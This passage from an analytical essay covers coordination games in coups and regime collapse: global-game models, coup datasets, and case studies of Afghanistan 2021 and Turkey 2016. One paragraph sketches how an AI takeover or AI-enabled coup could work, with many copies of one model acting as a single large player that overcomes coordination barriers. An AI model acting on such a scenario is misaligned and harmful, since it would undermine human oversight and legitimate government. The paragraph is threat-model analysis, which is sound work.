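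In the version with almost no private error, either every party joins or none does, so nobody ever joins an attempt that fails. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which larger errors remove. If gains and losses are equal and private errors are typically 0.1, about 84% of the parties join against an incumbent with a strength of 0.4, and 16% join against one with a strength of 0.6. Participation now changes gradually, but the outcome still flips at 0.5. A sharp tipping point is therefore compatible with coups that fail despite a fair number of participants.

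### News that everyone hears

The derivation depends on the party at the cutoff having no idea how its estimate ranks among the others, but public information gives it a clue. Suppose the whole country has heard a credible report that the incumbent is strong, and one commander's private sources suggest that it is weak. He may trust his own sources, but he will guess that most other commanders have private information closer to the report and will stay out.

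If public information is good enough, several outcomes become possible again. Angeletos and colleagues give the exact condition for a single outcome. Written in terms of typical errors, with σ for private information and τ for public information, it is

σ ≤ √(2π) × τ², or roughly 2.5 × τ²

If public information about the incumbent's strength is accurate to within 0.1, private information must be accurate to within 0.025 to guarantee one outcome. If public information is accurate to within 0.05, private information must be accurate to within about 0.006. Each time the public error halves, the private error must fall to a quarter of its previous size.

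Even within these limits, public news has far more influence than its content justifies. Suppose gains and losses are equal, the public error is 0.1 and the private error is 0.02. Because private information is five times as accurate, a sensible party gives the public report less than 4% of the weight when estimating the incumbent's strength. Raising the reported strength from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore raises each party's own estimate by only about 0.004, but it lowers θ* from 0.5 to about 0.23. Nearly all of that drop comes from the change in what each party expects the others to do.

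If the private error doubles to 0.04 and the report is 0.5, the condition fails. The tipping point can then be as low as 0.03 or as high as 0.97. Almost any incumbent in the contested range could survive or fall, just as in the threshold models.

Morris and Shin call the extra influence of public news the publicity multiplier, and they cite indirect evidence for it from advertising. The economist Michael Chwe found that companies pay more per viewer for very large audiences, such as the Super Bowl's, when they sell things that people want more if others buy them too, such as computers and beer but not batteries. A challenger's broadcast, like a Super Bowl advert, creates common knowledge among its viewers, which a hundred private phone calls do not.

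The incumbent's survival is also public news, as in Little's theory of coups. Angeletos and colleagues show that after a failed attack there is always a stable outcome in which nobody attacks again, but a second attack may become possible as the parties gather more private information. With equal gains and losses, suppose the first attack was so weak that it could only have toppled an incumbent with a strength of 0.3 or less. After it fails, the incumbent could still be weaker than 0.5, the limit for well-informed attackers, so they may eventually try again. If the first attack could have toppled an incumbent with a strength of up to 0.6, its failure rules out another attack once private information is very precise.

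In this repeated game, periods when no attack is possible can alternate with periods when one may or may not happen. The incumbent's strength can determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks. This holds even though its strength never changes. If its strength changed without the other parties seeing it, surviving an earlier attack would be weaker evidence that it was still strong, and some parties might again see signs of weakness so serious that they would attack regardless of what the others did.

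### When the incumbent shapes the information

So far the errors have been accidental, but an incumbent can try to make itself look stronger. If it could add 0.1 to everyone's estimate of its strength without anyone noticing, and θ* would otherwise be 0.5, incumbents with a true strength above 0.4 would survive. The success curve would still be a step, but the challenger would need a weaker opponent to win.

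People usually know that governments exaggerate. In Chris Edmond's 2013 model of information manipulation, citizens are rational and understand why the regime slants what they see. As Lukyanov and Makhmudova describe it, propaganda can still deter an attack, especially if citizens cannot fully separate the slant from the truth. A citizen who sees signs of strength may be looking at a strong regime or at a middling one that has spent resources to look strong.

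Lukyanov and Makhmudova's own model adds an opposition leader who slants the signals the other way. Both leaders know the regime's true strength but not how many partisans there will be, and both must spend resources to send messages. Neither spends anything if the regime is so weak that it will fall anyway or so strong that no attack could succeed, because messages would not change the outcome. The opposition spends more if it has more to gain from the regime's fall or if its messages take fewer resources. Both sides spend more if citizens' private signals are precise, because people then react more strongly to what they see.

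The last result depends on the assumption that citizens take every signal at face value, which the paper calls a serious drawback. Citizens did not do so in its example from Belarus, where the official result of the 2020 election gave President Lukashenko over 80% of the vote. That figure was so implausible that it helped bring people into the streets. The paper is also unclear about regimes close to the tipping point. It says they give up on propaganda, but in its formula for the case where success and failure matter equally, both sides slant the signals by the same positive amount, so their efforts cancel out.

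### One very large player

In the basic model, every party is too small to affect the outcome alone. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds a large one. The paper is about attacks on a currency that a central bank has promised to hold at a fixed rate. Many small traders and one large trader, modelled on the financier George Soros, decide whether to bet against the currency, and the bank abandons the fixed rate if they bet enough money.

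If all the traders are small and failure costs three times what success pays, θ* is 0.25, as before. If a single well-informed trader controls all the money, θ* is close to 1, because that trader doesn't need to coordinate with anyone and attacks whenever the money is sufficient. The same total force can therefore defeat an incumbent almost four times as strong if one actor controls it.

Most cases fall between the two. Corsetti and colleagues find that a large trader makes small traders more willing to attack even if they cannot see what it does, because they know it might attack too. This effect grows as the large trader's information improves relative to theirs, and can be slight or absent when its information is relatively poor. Attacks are always at least as likely with a large trader as without one, but making an existing large trader slightly bigger can make them less likely.

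The large trader has much more influence if it moves first and the others can see its move. Suppose it holds 30% of the total, and a trader again loses three times as much from a failed attack as it gains from a successful one. If the large trader joins, the small traders can count its 30% as committed, and the threshold θ* is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. If it stays out, the attack must succeed with the remaining 70%, and θ* is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. An incumbent with a strength of 0.3 would therefore fall if the large trader joined and survive if it stayed out.

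This calculation includes only the large trader's weight, but its move also gives the other traders information. If they think it is well informed and would not attack without a good chance of winning, they will take its attack as a sign that the incumbent is probably weak, and more of them will follow. The large trader can foresee this, so it can attack stronger incumbents than its own money would justify.

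Evidence from real markets is mixed. Corsetti and colleagues report that an international study group could not agree on whether large traders' tactics had been pivotal in the 1997 Asian financial crisis. An earlier International Monetary Fund study had concluded that hedge funds followed other investors rather than leading them. A big player has the same weight whether it leads or joins late, but if it joins late, the others have already made their choices.

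In an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup, the nearest equivalent to the large trader would be a company whose systems run much of the government's computing, or one AI model with copies in many ministries and firms. If the company publicly recognised the challenger, every official who depended on its services would have to reconsider whom to support at once. The copies of a single model would act as one large player if they all responded to the same evidence in the same way, even if they looked like thousands of small parties with separate users and instructions. The difficulty of coordinating protects an incumbent from a scattered crowd, but it would give little protection against these copies.

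## What the record of coups shows

Coups are a large historical sample of struggles in which people had to choose a side quickly. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh catalogued 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He also studied seven attempts in Ghana closely, using what Good Authority describes as hundreds of hours of interviews.

*A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes Singh's definition of a coup attempt as open action by some part of the armed forces, police or security services to overthrow the government. Singh counts an attempt as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and a substantively different one takes over. By the totals in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021), 238 of the attempts in Singh's data succeeded, or 51%. Singh leaves out plots that never reached open action,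 so this is the success rate of open attempts only.

### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh compares three views of what decides a coup. In the first, a coup is a battle. Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups, stresses secrecy, speed and the seizure of key targets, and expects the more capable side to win. Singh objects that both sides want to govern the country afterwards, so they avoid a destructive fight, and the losers usually surrender or flee. In the second view, a coup is an election, and officers back the side they agree with. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recalls a historian who described the July 1944 plot against Hitler as a ballot among the generals, nearly all of whom voted for Hitler. In the third view, which is Singh's own, a coup is a coordination game, and officers back the side they expect other officers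 to back.

If a coup is a battle, plotters need a radio station to direct their own troops and disrupt the government's. If it is an election, they need the station to explain why they deserve support. If it is a coordination game, they need it to announce that they have already won. *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay on Singh's book and two others, reports that plotters' broadcasts most often claim that they have won or, when nobody would believe that, that their victory is inevitable.

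Singh's theory also explains why coups are rarely bloody. The Strategy Bridge reports that officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. If most officers stop resisting as soon as their cause looks lost, a coup can end in a rout with little fighting. An allegiance cascade would look like this, although a government with no willing defenders would also fall without bloodshed.

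### Why generals succeed more often

Singh divides coups by the rank of the people who lead them. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle, and captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers lead coups from the bottom. Of the 471 attempts, 197 came from the middle or bottom. According to Orbach, Singh found that the chance of success rises with the leaders' rank. Singh argues that generals do better, despite having less direct command of troops, because they have the connections to control information and the standing to be believed when they say the army is behind them.

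Sutton (2016), reviewing *Seizing Power*, replies that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. A general can give orders to several colonels, and the data do not show how much of his advantage comes from those orders and how much from his credibility.

Rank is also an imperfect guide to who holds power. Albrecht and colleagues classify 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 by whether their leaders belonged to the political elite. The plotters in Egypt in 1952 included General Naguib, but they were political outsiders led by Colonel Nasser. Two years later Nasser, still a colonel but now a member of the ruling junta, pushed Naguib aside. Albrecht and colleagues therefore count the first coup as coming from below and the second as coming from above. In their data, too, coups from above are much more likely to succeed. But this may be because insiders have a better claim to speak for the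 army, more troops, or just easier access to the president's office.

Singh's other main statistical evidence is that a country's past coups help predict how the next one will end. He argues that officers use past results to judge whether a new attempt will work. The Strategy Bridge doubts this, because officers could easily blame earlier failures on the plotters' incompetence. Sutton points out that the statistical case rests on only these two patterns, rank and past outcomes. Both patterns could also appear if the chance of success rose smoothly with the challenger's power.

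### Making a fact

In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that the bluff of "making a fact" requires plotters to persuade each officer that they will win, and to convince everyone that everyone else expects this too. A broadcast can do this because it creates common knowledge. Singh thinks Twitter is much less useful to plotters because a user cannot tell who else has seen a post.

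Plotters also occupy parliaments and palaces, which have little military value. *Power Lies Trembling* explains these seizures as signals of strength that are hard to fake, because a weak group would struggle to take and hold a building that the government badly wants to keep. Even an officer who knows nothing else about the coup can see which side's soldiers hold the building.

A meeting of commanders can work the same way. A few people speak confidently for the coup, and someone asks whether anyone objects. Nobody wants to object first, and the silence makes it look as if everyone agrees. The coup can succeed this way even if almost everyone present opposes it, as in the frightened army example Davidson gave in the AXRP interview.

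Meetings can also help people who really do agree. In 1978, almost all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove President Acheampong, but a gathering without him would have looked suspicious. Acheampong then sent a general a letter criticising the military command. The general used it as a pretext for a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office. The meetings gave the officers common knowledge of what they all wanted, even though they gained no troops between the letter and the coup.

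On the last day of 1981, Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. According to *Power Lies Trembling*, the government helped him by broadcasting warnings about him and pleading with people not to cooperate, which made it look weak. Soldiers who heard the rumours couldn't tell how many others had joined, so their safest choice was to stand aside. The case suggests that a challenger can win with a tiny force, though Rawlings had already ruled Ghana for several months in 1979 and had a reputation that an unknown officer would have lacked.

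Control of the message does not always bring control of the army. The Strategy Bridge cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, in which the plotters created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested them. Singh says the coup nearly succeeded and counts it as support for his theory, while The Strategy Bridge argues that it shows loyalty winning over messaging. The plotters could have been close to a tipping point, but their defeat does not show how close they were.

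### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991, almost all the senior members of the Soviet government tried to take power while Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday. The army's leaders supported them. Singh chose the case as a hard test of his theory because the plotters lost despite having the rank and firepower to win.

The plotters' first mistake was letting Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, reach the Russian parliament. Yeltsin made speeches there against the coup, while his allies spread rumours that it was failing. According to Orbach, Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old generals whose officers and soldiers were deserting them. The plotters had surrounded the parliament with overwhelming force, but they argued and delayed the assault. They became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and cancelled the assault at the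 last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

Someone who compared only the two sides' forces would have predicted the wrong winner. The plotters' expectations mattered because an order to attack would have achieved nothing if the troops ignored it, and a public refusal would have shown every other unit that disobedience was possible. But nobody gave the final order, so it is not known whether the troops would have obeyed.

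The case is less useful for deciding between coordination and the election view. Yeltsin had won the Russian presidency in a popular vote two months earlier, and soldiers may have been unwilling to fire on his supporters whatever they thought other units would do. The battle view also explains part of what happened. *Power Lies Trembling* notes that if the plotters had captured Yeltsin in their first strike, he could not have won the contest over expectations.

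### Guinea-Bissau and Benin, 2025

Two coup attempts in West Africa, eleven days apart, began with similar announcements. In Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, the day before election results were due, officers including the head of the president's military office declared that a command drawn from all branches of the armed forces had taken over. The next day, General Horta N'Tam, the army's chief of staff, became transitional leader. In Benin on 7 December, soldiers under a lieutenant colonel, Pascal Tigri, announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops resisted, Nigeria sent fighter jets to help them, and Talon was back on television that evening.

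The results fit Singh's finding on rank. The officers in Bissau could plausibly claim to speak for the army, whereas the soldiers in Benin made their claim while the president was free and other units were fighting them. But Nigeria's jets also changed the balance of force, so Benin supports the battle view equally well. The coup in Guinea-Bissau may not have been a real contest. Former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, who was there as an election observer, called it a "ceremonial coup", and other critics accused President Embaló of staging it to block the release of the election results.

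### What Singh's evidence leaves open

Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983, so Ghanaian officers had unusual practice at guessing what their colleagues would do. Anderson argues that countries where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from countries such as Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with a history of democratic transitions. Officers in a country that has never had a coup have no past behaviour to go by, so their guesses about each other could vary widely.

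Orbach also criticises the 1950 starting date, which gives African and Latin American coups more weight and leaves out those in Europe, China and Japan between the wars. He offers two earlier cases in which ideology seems to have mattered. In one, the German plotters of July 1944 told officers that the whole army was with them, but both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. Once the radio announced that he had survived, even some of the plotters' supporters deserted them.

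In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's leaders were divided, and some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Many officers regarded him as divine, and support for the rebels vanished. Orbach takes this as evidence against Singh's claim that beliefs about politics hardly matter. But officers could also infer from the emperor's order what the others were likely to do. Shared loyalty and expectations about other officers both favored the emperor, so the outcome alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

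Interviews might separate them if people reported their past reasons accurately. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls plotters who convincingly blamed their coup on an elected leader's undemocratic acts. He later found that they had begun plotting, or at least considering a coup, years earlier. Officers who say they joined the likely winner may be reshaping their memories too, perhaps to avoid admitting that they supported a discredited cause, and nobody recorded what they believed on the day.

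### Fitting a global game to coups

Baker and colleagues try to infer those beliefs from statistics by applying a global game to about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Their data contain 10,764 country-years, each of which is one country in one year. Coup attempts took place in 839 of these and succeeded in 376.

The model separates the desirability of a coup from its feasibility. Desirability is what participants would gain from a successful coup compared with what they would lose from a failed one. Feasibility depends on the incumbent's strength. An attempt occurs whenever the gain is positive, and the global game then determines whether it succeeds. To tell the two apart in the data, Baker and colleagues assume that coup-proofing, such as creating rival security forces, affects feasibility but not the value of winning.

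They find that coups are less desirable in countries that are richer, growing faster or more democratic, and under regimes that have lasted longer. Coups are more desirable where there are protests. The estimates of feasibility are less certain because only years with coup attempts provide information about it.

To estimate how well participants know the incumbent's strength, Baker and colleagues need to know how many people joined each attempt. The data don't include this number, so the researchers treat conspiratorial coups as having less than 10% participation and popular coups as having more than 90%.

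| Participation | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (under 10%) | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 254 | 305 | 55% |
| Strong (over 90%) | 11 | 71 | 87% |

If participants had almost perfect information, participation would be all or nothing, so strong attempts that fail, or weak ones that succeed, are signs of poor information. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error in a participant's private information, σ, is about 1.0, measured in units of the typical variation in strength among incumbents that look alike on paper. Baker and colleagues say that 1.75 is typical once they include country characteristics, although one of their tables gives just under 1 for such a version. All three figures are below 2.5, the upper limit for the model to have a single outcome.

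An error of 1.0 means a participant's private information is no more accurate than a forecast from public statistics. Combining the two reduces the typical error from 1 to about 0.71. If the private information has an error of 1.75, combining it with the forecast reduces the typical error only from 1 to 0.87. If these estimates are right, people deciding whether to join a coup know little more about its prospects than a well-informed outsider does.

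The table is weak evidence for that conclusion. A coup that wins attracts supporters, so it may look popular afterwards because it succeeded. The Cline Center, which compiled the data, also uses "conspiracy" for plots that the authorities foiled before launch. If the 198 weak attempts are such plots, they failed by definition and can't be used to tell how many people would have joined.

The model also assumes that success jumps, rather than testing whether it does, because it adopts the sharp tipping point of the basic global game. In the model, participation decides the result only when the incumbent's strength is between 0 and 1. Because Baker and colleagues fix the standard deviation of strength at 1, at most 38% of attempts can fall in that range. The model therefore could not have found that side-switching decides most coups, even if it does.

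Baker and colleagues use the fitted model to estimate how the record of coups might have differed under other conditions, starting from 398 country-years with coup attempts. If every country had been more democratic by one standard deviation, there would have been about 370, or 7% fewer. A similar increase in coup-proofing leaves the number of attempts unchanged but raises the number of successes from 173 to about 200. As Baker and colleagues suggest, this odd result probably arises because weak governments are the ones that adopt coup-proofing.

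Better information hardly changes the number of successes, but it reduces the number of failed attempts with strong participation from three to about one, so fewer people join a losing side. Three cases are too few to support a strong conclusion, though they illustrate how information can change participation without affecting the outcome.

In both the coup-proofing and information exercises, the number of attempts stays the same because plotters in the model launch a coup whenever they would gain from winning, even if the incumbent is almost certain to defeat them. Real plotters can wait for a better moment.

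### Plotters choose their moment

In 1931 the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of Japanese officers, planned to massacre the country's political leaders. Orbach reports that it called off two plots when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed ready to resist. Neither plot would count as a coup attempt under Singh's definition. A list of attempts therefore contains mainly cases in which the plotters thought the odds were good enough to go ahead.

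Capozza bases his theory on the fact that plotters choose when to act. "Coups are launched, not drawn," he writes, meaning that attempted coups are not a random sample of possible ones. Plotters wait until the odds justify the risk, so the success rate of coups reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward, not anything about the regimes they attack.

Suppose the incumbent has 25 units of power and the plotters' strength grows slowly. In one country, the plotters' chance of winning follows the smooth ratio formula, with m = 3. In another, success jumps from impossible to certain at a tipping point, but the plotters know only that this point lies between 15 and 35 units. The table shows when they would launch a coup in each country.

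| Lowest chance plotters accept | Power at launch, smooth curve | Power at launch, hidden jump | Success rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 20 | 22 | 33% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 75% | 36 | 30 | 75% |

Plotters in both countries wait for the same odds, so the success rate would be the same, and a historian who saw only the outcomes could not tell which country had the jump. A rate near one half would mean that plotters stand to lose about as much from failure as they would gain from success.

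Many coups fail. If the chance of success jumped at a point that plotters could see and had time to wait for, they would nearly always win. So either there is no jump, or plotters can't see where it is, or they often have to act before they are ready.

Selection is another possible explanation for the success of generals. A general has a comfortable position to lose. If he would lose three times as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding, he needs a 75% chance of success before he acts. A sergeant who stands to gain twice what he could lose needs only 33%. Generals would then win more often because they are choosier, even if rank gave them no advantage in a coup already under way. Capozza says that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rates, which is much easier to explain if they wait for better odds than if coups are battles.

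The overall success rate of coup attempts is close to one half in most records. It ranges from 40% to 51% across the six datasets that Albrecht and colleagues compare. *Coups and Regimes* counts 245 successes in 491 attempts since 1950, and Timoneda reports that about half of all attempts since 1946 failed. According to Capozza, the rate has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer. *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, reports about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year in the early 2010s. If coups become harder, fewer plotters reach the odds of success they need before they will try, but those who do try still win about half the time.

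Africa fits this pattern less well. The Wilson Quarterly's *King Coup* reports that 26 of 54 attempts succeeded in the dozen years before 1990, and only 13 of 50 in the next dozen. The success rate fell from 48% to 26%, but the number of attempts hardly changed. Capozza's theory could explain this if plotters had become much more willing to take risks, but they may have been slow to notice that coups had become harder. Success rates also differ widely between countries. *Coups and Regimes* lists nine successes in 13 attempts for Haiti and none in 13 for Venezuela. If each Venezuelan attempt had had an even chance, the probability of 13 straight failures would have been less than one in 8,000. Some plotters evidently misjudge their chances or accept very poor ones.

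Coup attempts whose timing the plotters could not freely choose would reveal more about the success curve. If the police are about to arrest a group, it may have to launch at once, whatever its strength. With enough such cases, and a measure of each group's power before anyone joined it, a historian could compare groups just below a suspected tipping point with groups just above it. None of the datasets described here measures that starting power. Capozza's model suggests that counting members would not be enough, because power in a coup comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of government, and extra people without these add nothing.

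### Fear of the winner

Fear of a purge makes undecided people hurry to pick a side, so Capozza argues that a reputation for savagery helps a challenger. But beyond a certain point, greater vindictiveness hurts a side by making people less willing to join it, because they would be helping to install a government hardly worth serving.

An invented extension of the earlier global game shows how fear can first help a challenger and then hurt it. There, a penalty s for staying out always raised θ*, the strength of the strongest incumbent that an attempt could topple. Now suppose that the purge also reduces each supporter's reward from victory by s²/4, perhaps because the new government has lost its best officers. The formula becomes

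θ* = (b + s − s²/4) / (b + s − s²/4 + k)

With a reward of b = 1 and a loss from failure of k = 3, θ* is 0.25 without a purge. It rises to 0.40 when the penalty is 2, then falls back to 0.25 when the penalty is 4. Above about 4.8, the damage to the reward outweighs the fear of punishment, and nobody has a reason to join. In Capozza's model, extreme vindictiveness removes the risk of a coup because the state is no longer worth seizing.

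Capozza concludes that terror protects a regime when it is selective and topples it when it is indiscriminate. If loyalty keeps an officer safe, he has a strong reason to stay loyal, but if he may be shot anyway, he has little to lose by joining a plot.

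## Four histories: Afghanistan, Turkey, Mexico and OpenAI

Lists of coups record who won, but rarely the order in which people chose sides or what they had seen by then. Detailed accounts of single struggles fill some of that gap. They also help to check whether people chose a side because it looked likely to win or for other reasons.

### Afghanistan, summer 2021

When President Biden announced on 14 April 2021 that all American troops would leave Afghanistan, the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper. Four months later, Kabul fell to the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had fought the government for almost two decades. The table shows how Taliban territory grew. The district figures are from the Long War Journal, as quoted in Schroden's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (2021) and Axios' *Six Afghan provincial capitals fall to Taliban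 in four days* (2021). The counts of provincial capitals are from Axios, the broadcaster RFE/RL and *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction.

| Date in 2021 | Districts held by the Taliban | Districts held by the government | Provincial capitals held by the Taliban (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 77 | 129 | 0 |
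| Mid-June | 104 | 94 | 0 |
| Mid-July | 216 | 73 | 0 |
| 9 August | 229 | 66 | 6 |
| 13 August | – | – | 16 |
| 15 August | – | – | 33 |

The collapse came in two waves. The Taliban gained 27 districts in the two months to mid-June, then 112 in one month. Ruttig and Asadullah report in *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat* that 11 of Paktia province's 14 districts fell within six days, although more than 1,000 government and allied fighters were protecting them. The rural advance then slowed to 13 districts in three and a half weeks. In early August the Taliban turned to the cities, and almost every provincial capital fell within ten days.

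Most of the people who set this pace were formally on the government's side. They were commanders of isolated bases, district police chiefs, provincial governors and leaders of local militias, and each could fight, go home or make a deal.

The Taliban made it easy for government forces to surrender. Its fighters would cut the road to an outpost, and members of its "Invitation and Guidance Committees" would phone the commander or send village elders, offering to spare the soldiers if they handed over their weapons. In Laghman province, elders negotiated over seven outposts for ten days. They told the soldiers that no reinforcements were coming, and at least 120 soldiers and police left under safe passage. A police chief in Wardak province told reporters that he had received more than ten such calls before he surrendered in May. The governor of Ghazni gave up his province on 12 August in return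 for safe passage, and government forces arrested him when he reached their lines.

These offers put Capozza's advice about selective terror into practice, since soldiers usually lived if they surrendered and risked death if they held out. But the Taliban did not always keep its word. In some places, SIGAR reports, the Taliban later targeted people it knew had served in the security forces.

The Taliban also used each surrender to encourage others. It filmed handovers and posted videos of its fighters sitting behind desks in captured government offices. It falsely told commanders that the United States had secretly agreed to hand over their districts. A former senior official told SIGAR that police who had not been paid for months would sometimes accept the Taliban's offer of travel money and abandon their posts. Nearby army units would then assume that the police had made a deal, fear a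 massacre and run.

Those army units left because their neighbours' departure had exposed them, not to join a winner, and many soldiers who surrendered elsewhere went home. Desertion helps a challenger much less than defection, because the challenger still has to beat the forces that remain. In the made-up example from the first section, the challenger's chance of winning rises from 1.5% to 34% if the uncommitted parties go home instead of fighting for the incumbent, but to 96% if they join the challenger. The Taliban did gain some strength from each surrender, though, by capturing weapons and freeing prisoners.

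Unpaid wages and the American withdrawal, as well as the expectation of defeat, could explain the Afghan army's collapse. Late pay and corrupt commanders had troubled the Afghan forces for years, so they help explain why the army was fragile but not why it broke in 2021. The withdrawal explains the timing better. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, but most of that support ended after the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020. When the foreign contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft left, the share of Black Hawk helicopters fit to fly dropped from 77% in April and May 2021 to 39% in June.

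The withdrawal also changed what soldiers expected. General Sami Sadat, who commanded an army corps in the south, told SIGAR that after the 2020 agreement the average soldier went into "survival mode" and became open to offers. But soldiers who expected no helicopter to rescue them were often right. Losing American support weakened the army and also made its defeat look more likely, and the two effects are hard to separate.

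The dates are weak evidence that some surrenders set off others, which would explain the loss of 33 provincial capitals in ten days. The American withdrawal alone does not explain it, because more than 90% of it was complete by 6 July, a month before the first capital fell. Before the largest cities fell, RFE/RL quoted Schroden's warning that tribes, militias and families might "bandwagon with the Taliban as the seemingly stronger side". Aybak, a northern capital, fell without a shot after a prominent former member of parliament defected. In Kabul, a squadron commander had 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots ready to defend the city. He told SIGAR that once President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August, everyone who could fly an aircraft left the country.

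Exhaustion could also cause a sudden collapse. Kunduz fell after more than a month of fighting, and its defenders told a resident that they had run out of bread. Schroden rejects the claim that the Afghan forces did not fight, citing the more than 4,000 wounded Afghans the Red Cross treated in the first ten days of August. Several garrisons that had resisted for weeks gave way at about the same time, and they might have done so even if none had heard that the others were falling.

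The speed surprised specialists. In January 2021 Schroden compared the two sides on five factors, four of them material, and found that the Taliban had a slight military advantage that would grow over time. He expected the government to hold on around the cities until 2022. In hindsight, he concluded that including morale and propaganda would have shown a strong or even overwhelming Taliban advantage, though he acknowledges that such factors are much harder to assess than troops and aircraft. His error is also the kind a forecaster would make near a tipping point, where a modest misjudgement of people's willingness to fight leads to a large error about the result.

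### Turkey, July 2016

On 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. At about 10 p.m., fighter jets appeared over Ankara and tanks blocked the bridges across the Bosphorus in Istanbul. The plotters' targets included the headquarters of the general staff, the state broadcaster and Istanbul's main airport (Esen and Gumuscu, *Turkey*, 2017). The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, a former ally of Erdoğan. Gülen denied any involvement. The plotters were too few to hold the country, so they needed the rest of the army to join them or at least to stand aside.

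The Turkish plotters tried to make a fact, in Singh's phrase. Soldiers forced a state television presenter to read a statement at gunpoint, as *Turkey's media reels after 'nightmare' of coup* recounts. Plotters in the office of the chief of the general staff reportedly phoned two opposition parties to say that the operation had been ordered through the normal chain of command. The chief, General Hulusi Akar, was actually their prisoner. According to The Nation, he had refused to join them when they tried to persuade him and then to force him.

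An undecided officer watching television would have seen little sign that the plotters were winning. Their statement named no leader, and none appeared on screen. At about 11 p.m. the prime minister called the operation an insurrection on a news channel. The commander of the First Army phoned another channel to say that only a small group was involved, according to the pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt 4. The resistance of the public and attacks* (2016).

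Just after midnight, Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk, a channel whose owners his party had often attacked, through a video call on a presenter's phone. He asked people to fill the squares and retake the airport. Supporters and opponents learned simultaneously that he was alive, free and still giving orders, and every viewer knew that others were watching.

Erdoğan's call deserves only part of the credit for the crowds, because members of his party, the AKP, were already gathering at local offices. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, party officials had contacted 105,000 members within half an hour of the first news, and thousands of people blocked the gates of the local army base, keeping its tanks inside. Esen and Gumuscu cite a survey of people who took to the streets of Istanbul, in which 83% of those who went out before the president spoke had voted for the AKP in the previous election, compared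 with 90% of those who went out afterwards. The call reached Erdoğan's opponents but did not bring many of them into the streets. The survey does not show how much the call enlarged the crowds.

By early morning it was clear that most of the army had not joined the coup, and hundreds of soldiers surrendered. In *Why Turkey's coup failed, according to an expert* (2016), published the next day, Singh argues that this happened because the plotters failed to look like winners.

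Force and obstruction also mattered. Local authorities and construction firms parked thousands of trucks and earthmovers across roads and outside bases, which could stop tanks from leaving whatever their crews believed. Esen and Gumuscu suggest that the crowds may have discouraged many cautious officers from joining, but nobody recorded what the officers believed that night. The government arrested 151 of the country's 358 generals and admirals (42%), but the arrests are poor evidence of those beliefs because it was also using the occasion to purge people it distrusted.

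Most of the Turkish plotters were brigadier generals and colonels, which gave them middling odds from the start. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* reports the success rates Singh calculated for coups led from each level of the military: almost 70% for the top, just over 40% for the middle and under 30% for the bottom.

The opposition parties do not seem to have waited to see who would win. All three in parliament condemned the coup, although each had accused Erdoğan of becoming a dictator. The leader of the largest heard the news as his plane landed at about 11 p.m., before anyone could have known the outcome, and reportedly told an AKP politician on the same flight that he opposed any such attempt. Esen and Gumuscu argue that the parties preferred elections, even unfair ones, to an uncertain future under military rule. Their condemnation made it harder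 for the plotters to claim wide support.

Experts disagree about how close the coup came to succeeding. The political scientist Henri Barkey, interviewed in Young's *Coup and Countercoup in Turkey* (2017), thought it was doomed. DW's *Coup failure* argues that it might have gone quite differently if the team sent to seize Erdoğan at his hotel had arrived a few minutes earlier. At least two rebel aircraft harassed his plane that night without firing, and War on the Rocks treats their decision not to fire as the point where the plan began to break down. If DW is right, the outcome depended on Erdoğan's ability to appear on television, and a few hundred more soldiers might have made no difference.

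Attempts whose timing the plotters did not freely choose would reveal the most about the success curve, and Turkey's also comes close to being one. Turkish prosecutors said the coup was due to begin at 3 a.m., but the plotters brought it forward after an informant went to the intelligence service. They therefore moved while the country was awake and watching television. The rush also spoiled their plan, so we can't tell from their defeat how a coup of the same strength would have fared at 3 a.m.

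### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés captured the city in August 1521.

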